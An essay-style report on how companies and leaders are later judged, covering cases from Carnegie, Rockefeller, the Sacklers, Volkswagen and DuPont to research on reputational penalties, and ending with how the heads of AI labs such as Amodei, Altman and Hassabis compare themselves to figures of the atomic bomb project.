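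Politics probably helped Enbridge more than publicity did. The spill led Beth Wallace, who worked for the same federation, to ask where else the company's pipelines ran. She found Line 5, which lies on the lakebed where Lake Michigan meets Lake Huron, and her 2012 report started a campaign to close it. In the last weeks of 2018, the outgoing governor and the legislature passed a law that let Enbridge replace that stretch with a pipeline in a tunnel. The law shifted the debate from Enbridge's record to the merits of a tunnel. Bridge Michigan's *10 years later, Kalamazoo River spill still colors Enbridge pipeline debate* describes how this split the opposition into people who would accept a tunnel and people who wanted the pipeline gone. It is unclear how much Enbridge's lobbying contributed to the law, and households that heated with Line 5's propane had their own reasons to support the law.

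The dispute has also kept the spill in people's minds. Liz Kirkwood, who runs a group opposed to Line 5, told Bridge Michigan that without the spill few people would know the pipeline existed. Cheryl Vosburg, director of the river's watershed council, still worried that the spill itself was fading from memory. In July 2025, campaigners marked the fifteenth anniversary beside the river, and most of the speeches were about Line 5, according to Michigan Public's *Environmental groups use anniversary of Kalamazoo River oil spill* (2025).

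Michigan Public reports on Enbridge even though the company is one of its corporate supporters, a relationship the station discloses in those reports. Sponsorship can also cause a scandal. In 2015 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation investigated Enbridge's involvement at the University of Calgary, and *Big Oil U* (McCartney and Gray, 2018) analysed 70 news stories from the controversy that followed.

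### Carnegie and Rockefeller

Carnegie argued in an 1889 essay that the rich should give away their fortunes while they were alive. Three years later his managers set out to break the union at his steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania. They brought in 300 armed guards from the Pinkerton detective agency, and at least ten people died in the battle with strikers. Carnegie was in Scotland, but he had approved of confronting the union, and newspapers in Britain and the United States attacked him. He gave far more after selling his company in 1901, and by his death in 1919 he had given away about $350 million, some of it for more than 2,500 libraries.

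In 1904, unions in Wheeling, West Virginia, remembering the Homestead strike, helped defeat a plan for a Carnegie library. But most towns took the money, and their libraries went on serving people who had never heard of the strike.

Rockefeller had given to churches since his first job as a clerk, so he did not take up charity to answer his critics. His company, Standard Oil, came to control about 90 percent of American oil refining. From 1902 to 1904, the journalist Ida Tarbell described in *McClure's* magazine how it had used secret railway discounts to crush its competitors. In 1905, a group of Congregational ministers denounced his $100,000 gift to their church's missions as "tainted money". They later learned that the missions board had asked him for it. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

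Congress refused to charter a foundation for Rockefeller, so he got a charter from New York State in 1913. The next year, militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado. Rockefeller's family controlled the mining company. About twenty people died, eleven of them children. Rockefeller's gifts eventually came to about $540 million and paid for the founding of the University of Chicago and the research that produced a yellow fever vaccine.

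### Why giving failed for the Sacklers

Arthur, Mortimer and Raymond Sackler were doctors who bought a small drug company, later called Purdue, in 1952. In the 1970s they gave $3.5 million towards a new wing of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Arthur died in 1987, and his brothers bought his share. Purdue began selling OxyContin in 1996 and assured doctors that patients rarely became addicted to it.

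A court case exposed much of this in 2007, when a Purdue company and three executives pleaded guilty to misleading the public about the drug. Prosecutors charged none of the Sacklers, and museums accepted the family's money for another decade. According to the Supreme Court, the family withdrew about $11 billion from Purdue over roughly that decade.

The Sackler family's reputation collapsed between 2017 and 2019. Two long magazine articles in October 2017 linked the donors to OxyContin. The photographer Nan Goldin, who had been addicted to the drug, led protests inside museums, some of which owned her work and could not easily ignore her. Then a lawsuit by the state of Massachusetts revealed emails from Richard Sackler, Raymond's son and a former head of Purdue. The Louvre removed the Sackler name in 2019, the Metropolitan in 2021 and Oxford University in 2023. Harvard decided in 2024 to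 keep a museum named after Arthur Sackler, who had died before OxyContin existed.

| Donor | When the worst became widely known | Main period of giving | What happened to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie | 1892 | 1901–1919 | Still in use |
| Rockefeller | 1902–1914 | 1890s–1920s | Still in use |
| Sackler family | 2017–2019 | 1970s–2010s | Removed by many institutions |

The order of events explains much of the difference. A town that took Carnegie's money in 1903 already knew about Homestead, so no later discovery could embarrass it. The museums had put up the Sackler name as an honour, which looked worse with each document that came out. But they could have investigated after the guilty pleas of 2007, so ignorance only partly excuses them.

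The cases differed in more than timing. Carnegie had left the steel business by the time he gave away most of his money, and a court had broken up Standard Oil, while Purdue was still selling OxyContin as overdose deaths rose. Carnegie and Rockefeller also gave away much larger shares of their fortunes than the Sacklers, who owned Purdue, and they founded institutions whose work people could admire for its own sake. Three cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most. Bill Gates, who turned to philanthropy after the antitrust case against Microsoft, fits the pattern of Carnegie and Rockefeller, although his later troubles were unrelated to software.

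In October 2026, a bankruptcy judge refused to halt the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, Colliander (2026) reports in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*. The proceeds will go towards a $7.4 billion opioid settlement, most of which the Sackler family is funding. Purdue's business has passed to a company with a new name, Knoa Pharma (2026), which appointed a chief executive in July.

Museums have grown warier of corporate sponsors too. London's Science Museum let BP's funding of its teacher-training academy lapse in 2026, after a relationship of nearly 25 years. Schrader (2026) reports in *Science Museum ends BP sponsorship of training academy* that records released that year showed the oil company could veto decisions about the programme. Removing a donor's name ends an honour the donor no longer deserves, but it also stops visitors from learning who paid for the building.

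### The quarrel over the robber barons

Historians have revised their view of Carnegie and Rockefeller several times, and their gifts were only part of the reason. In *The Robber Barons* (1934), Matthew Josephson portrayed the great industrialists as predators who had seized the country's resources and corrupted its politics. He offered little new evidence, drawing heavily on earlier critics such as Tarbell. But he was writing in the Depression, when many readers were ready to think the worst of big business.

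Allan Nevins, a historian at Columbia University, defended Rockefeller in a two-volume biography in 1940. The family had opened its papers to him, which gave him new evidence. He accepted many of the damaging facts, including the secret railway discounts, but pointed out that competitors had taken discounts too. He thought Rockefeller had brought order to a wasteful industry. In a 1954 debate with Josephson in the *Saturday Review*, he argued that historians had been too hard on the men who built the industries that later helped win two world wars.

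That last argument is weak because it credits Rockefeller with helping to defeat Hitler, which he could not have foreseen when he was building refineries in the 1870s. The rest of Nevins's case is compatible with much of Josephson's, since a man can organise an industry well and still cheat his competitors. The Rockefeller family influenced which historian could answer Tarbell by deciding when to open the papers and to whom.

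Alfred Chandler, a business historian at Harvard, mostly put the question of character aside. In *The Visible Hand* (1977) he argued that large companies run by salaried managers took over industries where new machinery could process a huge, steady flow of material, because managers could coordinate each stage more cheaply than a chain of separate firms could. Standard Oil, for example, closed many small refineries and concentrated production in a few big ones, which lowered the cost of kerosene. If Chandler is right, a few large firms would probably have dominated oil refining even if Rockefeller had been a gentler man.

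Chandler's book does not refute Josephson. Rockefeller looks better in it partly because Chandler was not asking whether Rockefeller had behaved well. Critics complained that Chandler left out workers and politics, and the deaths at Homestead have little place in a study of how managers coordinate production.

Scholars have gone back to the documents on narrower questions. Tarbell and others had accused Standard Oil of selling below cost to ruin its rivals. The economist John McGee read the record of the government's lawsuit and concluded in 1958 that the company had not done this systematically, since buying a rival was usually cheaper than bankrupting it. In 2007 James Dalton and Louis Esposito examined the same record and found considerable evidence of the practice. In *Railroaded* (2011), the historian Richard White revived the old accusations against railway executives with better evidence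 than Josephson had, using their private letters to argue that many of them were both corrupt and bad at running railways.

### A new name at Philip Morris

In January 2003 Philip Morris Companies, the parent of the cigarette maker, renamed itself Altria. The company said it did so because it also owned other businesses, including most of Kraft Foods. *Altria Means Tobacco* (2003), a study of the industry's internal papers by Elizabeth Smith and Ruth Malone, found that executives had been planning the change for more than a decade, hoping it would shield the rest of the group from hostility to cigarettes.

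Philip Morris's new name, Altria, did little to protect it in court. The change did not move any liabilities, unlike DuPont's creation of Chemours, and in 2006 Judge Kessler found both Altria and its cigarette subsidiary liable. Altria gave up its stake in Kraft the next year, which left it mainly a tobacco company again. Lawyers and journalists could easily connect the two names, but the change may still have helped the company's reputation among people who never did.

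### Volkswagen and the commissioned history

Volkswagen took nearly the opposite approach to its Nazi past. In 1986 it commissioned the historian Hans Mommsen to investigate, and in 1996 he and Manfred Grieger published a book of about a thousand pages. They documented how the company had exploited thousands of forced labourers during the war, including concentration camp prisoners.

Volkswagen was candid about the facts, but it maintained that it had no legal duty to pay compensation and set up a fund for survivors only in 1998, when it faced lawsuits in America. Janssen's *Corporate Historical Responsibility (CHR)* (2013) uses the company as its example and concludes that leaders must stop putting liability first if they want to repair relationships with victims. Volkswagen also created an exchange for young people from Germany and Eastern Europe, with seminars at Auschwitz. *A framework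 for dealing with corporate legacies of irresponsibility* (Vives-Gabriel, 2025) presents the exchange as a reform that marks a break with the past.

Volkswagen's managers do not seem to have drawn any general lesson about honesty from the 1940s. In 2015 the company admitted fitting millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. In 2016 Grieger, by then the company's historian, left after criticising a study of the wartime record of its subsidiary Audi, and dozens of German historians protested. Volkswagen later commissioned a history of its Brazilian subsidiary's cooperation with the military dictatorship, but in 2025 a Brazilian court ordered it to pay 165 million reais over slave-like conditions on a ranch it had run in the 1970s and 1980s.

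The commissioned history has nonetheless lasted well as a way of protecting a reputation. Volkswagen's use of forced labour is already public knowledge, so a journalist cannot damage the company by revealing it. Carnegie had the same advantage when he gave away his money. The Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian, similarly paid for independent research into the newspaper's founders' links with slavery. It published the findings in 2023 with an apology and a ten-year programme of restorative justice.

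A company that has not done this can run into trouble even when it tries to do something decent. Vives-Gabriel describes how the German chemical company Degussa won a contract to supply materials for a Holocaust memorial and faced a backlash because it had once profited from poison gas for the death camps. It might have avoided the backlash by declining the contract or by donating the materials without publicity.

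These confessions came late, however. Volkswagen hired Mommsen forty-one years after the war, and the Guardian's founders had been dead for well over a century. The managers who commissioned the research had done nothing wrong themselves, so they had little to fear from it. A company has much more to lose when its current executives made the harmful decision, so its openness about old wrongs is poor evidence that it would disclose recent ones.

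### Forgetting that worked

When a company succeeds in making the public forget something, little evidence of the effort remains, so researchers mostly study attempts that eventually failed, like the tobacco companies' concealment. This probably makes such attempts look less effective than they are.

A fairer test would start from a list of accidents that officials compiled at the time and check which ones people still remember. A 2009 study of American coal mining by Peter Madsen, which Mena and colleagues cite, comes close to this. Madsen found that mining companies learned from large disasters at other firms and to some extent avoided accidents of their own afterwards, but forgot smaller accidents much sooner. The study measured safety lessons inside the industry rather than public blame, and it does not show whether any of the forgetting was deliberate.

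## Does the prospect of later judgement change what leaders do?

The prospect of later judgement more often changes how leaders carry out a project than whether they go ahead with it. DuPont provides two examples. It feared being blamed for war profits, so it charged a fee of only one dollar to build plutonium plants, but it still built them. In 1975 it publicly promised to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful, but it only announced in 1988 that it would stop.

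### One dollar for the plutonium plants

DuPont supplied about 40 percent of the Allies' gunpowder in the First World War, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Critics later called the company a "merchant of death" and accused it of encouraging the war to make money. In 1934 a Senate committee questioned members of the du Pont family about their profits.

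In the autumn of 1942, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, asked DuPont to make plutonium. Its managers doubted that it was possible and feared an accident that might devastate the surrounding area. They agreed after Groves told them that the president considered the work essential and that Germany might be attempting the same thing. The government would pay all costs, and DuPont would take a profit of one dollar.

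Walter Carpenter, DuPont's wartime president, admitted in an interview with the writer Stephane Groueff that the fee was "not entirely unselfish on our part". He thought the old accusation was silly, but expected to hear it again if the company made money from another weapon. He also insisted that the government bear all the risk, because a bad enough accident could have wiped out the company.

The fear of blame therefore changed DuPont's profit and what it could say in its own defence, but it did not stop the work. DuPont built the plant at Hanford, in Washington State, that produced the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Refusing might have damaged its reputation more, since the country was at war and the government could have found another contractor. Few people at DuPont had a chance to object. By Carpenter's account, an executive committee of about nine made the decision and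 a board of thirty ratified it without further discussion.

DuPont gave up Hanford after the war, but soon agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb at Savannah River in South Carolina, again for a dollar. DuPont's new president, Crawford Greenewalt, told shareholders the company had not wanted the job, TIME reported. The magazine attributed this reluctance to the "merchant of death" label and to three government lawsuits that sought to break DuPont up.

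The company ran Savannah River until March 1989, according to the American Institute of Physics' *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Company Atomic Energy Division records*. That year, evidence emerged that DuPont had failed to report serious safety problems at the plant, according to the Corporate Research Project's *DuPont*, a critical profile of the company. The one-dollar fee was a good defence against the accusation DuPont remembered from the previous war, but not against the accusation that it had failed to report safety problems.

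### The promise to stop making CFCs

When Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make them. On 30 June 1975 the company advertised in The New York Times that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. According to *Du Pont*, a paper by the campaign group Greenpeace, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman about two weeks later calling the theory "a load of rubbish".

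The promise left DuPont to decide which evidence was reputable. Linden (1993) reports in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield that protects* that the company set a tough standard and challenged Rowland at every turn. DuPont scientists later acknowledged that researchers had largely established in the 1970s that CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere. Yet in 1982 one of their colleagues still argued in print that CFCs were short-lived.

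DuPont spent $15 million looking for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s, then nearly stopped the research after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election and new regulation became unlikely. It had some good reasons to wait. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, note that the National Academy of Sciences had predicted an ozone loss of 16 percent, but that its 1982 and 1983 reports suggested only 2 to 4 percent. Customers were also unlikely to pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

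DuPont's statements to scientists about its own market are harder to excuse. The milder forecasts were reassuring only if production stayed flat, and the company's representatives kept saying it would. When the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in a 1984 talk that the market was growing, a DuPont manager called him irresponsible. Output was in fact rising by about 7 percent a year. DuPont maintains that it did not know this until 1986. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had believed the company, told Linden, "we now know that they were stating lies."

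In June 1986, a year after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, two DuPont scientists modelled the effect of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September the company came out in favour of a worldwide limit. DuPont still saw no immediate hazard, but thought substitutes could be on sale in about five years if governments or the market provided an incentive.

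By then DuPont also had a commercial reason to want a limit on CFCs. Ordinary CFCs had become barely profitable, and the company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few customers would pay that price unless governments restricted the cheaper product. Maxwell and Briscoe consider the 1986 decision the critical moment in the controversy.

Governments agreed in September 1987 to halve CFC production, and soon afterwards aircraft measurements linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in March, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Later that month, an international panel announced that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere. Within days DuPont said it would end production entirely, but it gave no timetable, the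 Los Angeles Times noted in *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. In 1991 the company set 1996 as the date for ending CFC production, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

Heckert believed that DuPont had kept its word. In *Richard E. Heckert*, a 1994 oral history with James Bohning, he said that the company had decided three days after it received the definitive study. Another official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may be true, but the company had had two years to work them out. The study probably did determine when DuPont acted, but by then the promise had come to cost little to keep.

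Concern for reputation had its clearest effect on DuPont's announcement that it would stop making CFCs. The company's vice-president for external affairs argued that other producers would withdraw first if DuPont waited, and he wanted it to get the largest share of the public credit. DuPont went ahead alone, even though this worried customers who had been its political allies for more than a decade and owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs.

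### How Heckert was remembered

Heckert received much of the personal credit. DuPont was releasing PFOA throughout his time in charge, but when he died in 2010, The Wall Street Journal remembered him for ending the production of chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer and for ending DuPont's work on nuclear weapons. Shapira and Zingales cite this obituary as evidence that the company's pollution did little harm to its chief executives' reputations.

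The obituary's praise is fair but incomplete. He did make the decision, but he had sat on DuPont's executive committee since 1973 and became president in 1981, so he was also near the top when the search for substitutes lapsed. He said DuPont could act promptly because it had begun spending heavily on substitutes soon after the problem came to light, but he did not mention the years when that spending had nearly stopped. *The chemistry for success*, a 2004 alumni profile from the University of Illinois College of LAS, praises his work on factory safety and the law on toxic substances but does not mention CFCs.

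Later assessments of DuPont are less generous. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school case study, describes "nearly two decades of tergiversation" before the announcement and asks why the company did not act in the early 1970s. An executive who had pushed for substitutes in 1981, before the ozone hole was famous, might not have earned the praise Heckert did.

### Did an obituary create the Nobel Prizes?

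When Alfred Nobel's brother Ludvig died in Cannes in April 1888, a French newspaper is said to have confused him with Alfred, the Swedish inventor of dynamite, and printed the headline "The merchant of death is dead". In the usual version of the story, Alfred read it and was so appalled that he left his fortune to fund the Nobel Prizes.

Alfred Nobel is said to have founded his prizes after reading a premature obituary of himself, and part of this story is well documented. On 15 April 1888, *Le Figaro* printed a short notice announcing the death of the inventor of dynamite, a man it said would be very difficult to pass off as a benefactor of humanity. But historians have not found the famous "merchant of death" headline in any newspaper of the time, or a letter in which Nobel connects an obituary with his will. The story is still plausible. His final will of 1895 rewards those who have conferred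 "the greatest benefit" on humankind, but the phrase was common enough to be only weak evidence that an obituary influenced him.

The evidence for other influences on Nobel is better. He corresponded for years with the Austrian peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner, and in January 1893 he wrote to her about founding a peace prize. A will he signed that March already left much of his estate to reward scientific discoveries. He had no children and disapproved of large inheritances.

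In 1894, six years after the obituary that supposedly shocked him, Nobel bought Bofors, a Swedish ironworks that he developed as a maker of guns. The usual moral of the story also leaves this out. If the obituary did move him, he changed what would happen to his money after his death but stayed in the arms business.

### What markets punish

The finance scholar Jonathan Karpoff and his colleagues have measured how much companies lose when news of their misconduct breaks. They compare the fall in a company's share price with what the wider market would predict, and then subtract the parts they can explain in other ways:

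reputational loss = fall in market value − legal penalties − correction of false accounts

The remainder should reflect the worse terms the company can now expect from customers, suppliers and lenders. For example, a customer who no longer trusts the company's guarantees will pay less for its products.

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin examined 585 companies that American regulators pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. For each dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus $0.36 to expected legal penalties and $2.71 to damaged reputation. The reputational loss was about seven and a half times the legal penalty.

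The results for pollution were very different. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that when companies broke environmental laws, their shares fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, which implied almost no reputational loss. On these averages, a company facing $100 million in legal penalties could expect to lose about another $750 million if it had lied to investors, but close to nothing more if it had polluted illegally.

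John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found the same division in Britain in a 2017 study of fines on financial firms. The damage to share prices averaged almost nine times the fine, but only because of cases where a firm had wronged its customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, share prices rose slightly, if anything.

The people responsible for false accounts also suffer personally. In a companion study, Karpoff, Lee and Martin traced 2,206 people whom American authorities had named as responsible for financial misrepresentation, and found that 93 percent had lost their jobs by the time enforcement ended. DuPont's managers faced no similar consequences over PFOA. An executive who compared the two cases would have much more reason to fear cheating investors than harming a town.

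These studies include only companies that were caught, and they rely on share prices, which don't measure moral opinion. They also calculate reputational loss as a remainder, so it includes the effect of anything else investors learned at the same time, such as that the business was weaker than they had thought.

### What changes a company's ranking

*Fortune*'s ratings come closer to measuring opinion, though only opinion within business. Nardella, Brammer and Surdu (2020), in *Shame on who?*, matched the ratings from 2005 to 2012 with reports of corporate irresponsibility, such as product recalls and human rights abuses. Across 1,518 observations, each covering one company in one year, they found that an incident alone did not lower a company's score the following year.

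Court findings that a company was responsible made more difference. Among the quarter of companies with the best records on social responsibility, each such finding went with a fall in reputation of about 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Nardella and colleagues attribute this to hypocrisy, since the raters had expected better of these companies. Across all companies the fall was only 0.12 points, and the evidence for it was weak.

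The companies with the worst records lost about 0.65 points when an incident harmed a vulnerable group such as children or disabled people, whether or not a court had ruled. Perhaps the raters gave well-regarded firms the benefit of the doubt and readily believed accusations against the others. If so, a good reputation protects a company during the years when its managers are deciding whether to admit a problem, and hurts it only after a verdict.

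Nardella and colleagues found that angrier and sadder press coverage was associated with slightly better reputation ratings, particularly among the most responsible firms. They suggest that bad publicity prompts companies to repair their image. But they measured anger and sadness by multiplying the share of emotional words by the total length of the coverage, so the figure may partly reflect how prominent a company was. They also point out that yearly ratings would not show a reputation that fell and recovered between surveys.

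### Experiments on legacy

Leaders may care how people remember them even when a bad reputation would not cost them money. Psychologists have tested whether this legacy motive makes ordinary people more generous to the future. In a 2012 paper, Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and colleagues had some participants read about a death and others read something neutral, then asked them all how much of a possible cash prize they would give to charity. Those who had read the neutral text gave less to a charity that served future needs than to one that served present needs. Reading about death reversed this preference. Wade-Benzoni and colleagues think that reminders of death make people want to leave something that will outlast them.

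Psychology studies that remind people of death have had mixed results, however. In Many Labs 4, a replication project, 21 laboratories tested about 2,200 people and could not reproduce a well-known finding that thinking about death makes Americans defend their country more strongly. The project did not measure generosity, so it does not refute Wade-Benzoni's result, but it is a reason to test that result in a large replication.

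*How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015), by Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber, examined the link between concern for one's legacy and environmental behaviour. In a pilot study of 245 people, those who cared more about leaving a positive legacy also reported doing more for the environment. In the main experiment, some of the 312 American adults first wrote a short essay about how they wanted future generations to remember them. All of them could then give part of a possible $10 bonus to a charity that plants trees. The essay writers gave $3.34 on average, compared with $2.34 for the others, and also expressed somewhat stronger belief in climate change and more intention to act on it.

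That is a 43 percent increase from a few minutes of writing, and such a short exercise would be worth using if it worked on executives. But the difference was one dollar, out of money participants did not yet have, and they chose immediately after writing the essay. The DuPont managers who decided against an incinerator in 1984 would have had to give up profits every year, in front of colleagues who wanted them. Neither experiment included anyone running a company or measured whether the effect lasted until the next day.

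Evidence from real executives is scarce and indirect. If chief executives cared strongly about their legacy, those about to retire might invest more in projects that would pay off after they left. But in 1991 Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan found that chief executives tended to spend less on research in their final years in office. Two years later, Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman argued that poor company performance explained most such changes. Neither pair examined what the executives hoped to be remembered for.

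### Presidents and war

A wish to be remembered could also do harm if historians admire the wrong things. In *War and Presidential Greatness* (2012), the economists David Henderson and Zachary Gochenour found that historians ranked American presidents higher when a larger share of the population had died in war during their presidencies, even after accounting for other explanations. Henderson and Gochenour worry that a president who wants to be called great will notice this. The psychologist Dean Simonton had already found in the 1980s that presidents who spent more years at war were rated more highly.

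The obvious objection is that the same crises produced both the deaths and the reputations. Historians admire Abraham Lincoln because he preserved the Union and ended slavery, and he could not have done either without winning the Civil War. Franklin Roosevelt led the country through the Depression and most of the Second World War. It would be odd to conclude that more military deaths would have raised either president's ranking.

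With only about forty presidents to compare, the result can also depend heavily on Lincoln, Roosevelt and Woodrow Wilson. The Civil War killed roughly 2 percent of Americans, the Second World War about 0.3 percent and the First World War about 0.1 percent. For most presidents, the figure is close to zero. George Washington ranks near the top without having fought a major foreign war in office, and Vietnam damaged Lyndon Johnson's reputation.

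The correlation therefore does not show that starting a war would improve a president's ranking, and Johnson's experience suggests that a war could easily lower it. Henderson and Gochenour also have not shown that any president went to war for the sake of his later reputation. But part of their complaint still holds, because a president who quietly avoids a war gives historians much less to write about. Warren Harding, who negotiated a reduction in armaments, ranks near the bottom.

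### Being remembered as good or as important

Someone who wants to be remembered as good has a reason to avoid causing harm, but also a reason to hide any harm already done. A leader who would rather be remembered as important has a reason to take on the largest project available, and may accept a serious risk of disaster rather than leave it to somebody else. Herostratus, for example, is said to have burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus in 356 BC so that people would know his name. The Ephesians banned any mention of his name, but a historian recorded it.

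The experiments cover only the first of these wishes. Zaval and colleagues studied positive legacies, and their participants could only keep the money or give it to a charity. They could not become famous by doing something dangerous. The rankings of presidents measure greatness, which mixes the two wishes together, but the wishes conflict when the biggest thing a leader could do is not a good one.

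Most leaders probably believe that they acted rightly. As a young soldier, Heckert worked on the atomic bomb at Oak Ridge. Nearly fifty years later, he told Bohning that his reaction to the bombing had been "very positive, and that's never changed", because he thought it had saved a great many lives on both sides. He was equally satisfied with DuPont's record on CFCs. He may have been right about either or both, but someone so sure of his record would have had little reason to fear the judgement of historians.

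## What do the heads of AI labs expect of history, and how are they judged now?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, have both compared their work to the making of the atomic bomb. A biographer has made the same comparison about Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have said little about how AI will affect the way people remember them. There is better evidence that executives at the leading labs expect the public to turn against them, possibly within a year.

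### Why Amodei prefers Szilard to Oppenheimer

Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project, and has likened himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) takes this account from *The AGI Chronicles*, a 2026 book by the technology journalist Kevin Roose. In June 2026, the interviewer in Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* asked Amodei whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer. He said he identified most with Szilard and saw Oppenheimer as "a failure case". He argued that AI would end well only with checks and balances everywhere, not with "larger-than-life personalities" at the centre.

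Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who fled Germany in 1933 and that autumn thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases the particles that set off the next. He urged other physicists to keep their results secret from Germany. In 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb and helped start the American project. By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered, and Szilard and about seventy colleagues signed a petition against bombing Japan unless it first received public terms and a chance to surrender. President Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

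Szilard's example gives Amodei a reason to build something he considers dangerous. The argument is that once physicists knew a bomb was possible, somebody would make one, so it was safer for America to build one before Germany did and argue about restraint afterwards. Amodei reasons similarly about AI. If companies build it too fast, humanity may lose control of it, but if they build it too slowly, "the authoritarian countries could win" (quoted in Pillay, 2025, *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*). VandeHei finds it unclear whether the reckless rival Amodei has in mind is China or Altman, whom Amodei deeply distrusts.

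Szilard's life is much better evidence for building first than for seeking restraint later. He had great influence in 1939, when he wanted the government to start work on a bomb, and almost none in 1945, when he wanted it to hold back. The German programme was never close to a bomb, which Szilard could not have known in 1939. But the American project continued after the danger of a German bomb had passed, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on grounds of conscience.

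Amodei can also withhold a model from general release, whereas Szilard could only petition the people in charge. In 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking, a decision that Amodei says hurt the company "enormously commercially". This power makes his hope of restraint more realistic than Szilard's, but also makes him more responsible for what his company builds. Szilard is a flattering choice, too, because people who have heard of him mostly remember his warnings, whereas they associate Oppenheimer with Hiroshima.

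When Amodei talks about being judged, he usually means by people alive today. In Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said of his break with OpenAI, "we'll see who wins in the court of public opinion". He also hopes to use reputation against his competitors, arguing that if most of the industry behaves well, the remaining companies will look bad unless they follow. When he takes a longer view, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that AI "will test who we are as a species", a test of humanity rather than of the people who run the labs.

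Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela have thought about how social media companies lost their good reputation. They told Bloomberg Originals that Anthropic was lucky to come after those companies because it could prepare for problems such as damage to children's mental health. They were unsure whether the companies would act differently if they could go back knowing what they know today.

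### Altman, Hassabis and Oppenheimer

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk to ask whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman then ran, should "start a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk's lawyers later filed the email in court. In 2023 Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer to The New York Times, saying that "technology happens because it is possible", and mentioned that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. Someone who believes a technology is inevitable can admit to building it without accepting much blame for its existence.

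Sam Altman has talked about the danger of AI since at least 2015, when he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Pillay. After ChatGPT's early success he said people should be happy that its makers were "a little bit scared", a remark The New Atlantis quotes. In April 2026 an attacker firebombed his home in San Francisco. Altman then wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to an April column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) series. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* notes that he was also responding to a critical investigation of him in The New Yorker. These remarks show that he thinks AI is dangerous, but not how he expects people to remember him.

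That investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, opens with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, doubting that Altman should have his "finger on the button" of a superhuman AI, according to Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026). Sue Yoon, a former board member, thought Altman was no "Machiavellian villain" but could convince himself of the ever-changing claims in his sales pitches (Mother Jones, 2026). If she is right, he could sincerely feel responsible, but his sincerity would do little to help outsiders predict what he will do next.

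Hassabis has spoken more about responsibility than about history. In February 2025 he said that the people leading AI carried "a huge amount of responsibility", "probably too much". He has called for international bodies to monitor the technology, with CERN, the European physics laboratory, as one model. According to VandeHei, Hassabis once expected scientists and world leaders to govern the lab that developed advanced AI, and to show the results to the public only after solving the big problems. He sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and now has to compete in a race he did not want.

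Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography *The Infinity Machine* came out in 2026, compares Hassabis to Oppenheimer. He writes that Hassabis "wants to do good, but can he be good?" and adds that Oppenheimer created the bomb but could not control its use. The passage, which appears in an announcement by the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a fellow, understates Oppenheimer's part in how the bomb was used. In June 1945 he and three other scientists advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly against Japan, advice that Szilard was trying to overturn. When the government later cleared Oppenheimer's name, it addressed his loyalty, not his advice on using the bomb.

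According to a *Book review* on the website GreaterWrong, Mallaby shows Hassabis identifying with two figures. One is the pure scientist who wants to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did. The other is Ender Wiggin, the boy hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, who wins a war against an alien species and learns only afterwards that he has destroyed it. In the sequel, people who once celebrated Ender have come to regard him as a monster. Hassabis seems to admire Ender for his pivotal role between two kinds of intelligence, but it would be a stretch to conclude that he expects the same fate.

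Mallaby interviewed Hassabis mostly in a pub near the family's home in north London. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* suggests that Mallaby's book uses this ordinary setting to contrast him with Musk and Altman. A subject who gives a biographer a lot of time can influence his own early reputation, as the Rockefellers did when they opened their papers to Allan Nevins.

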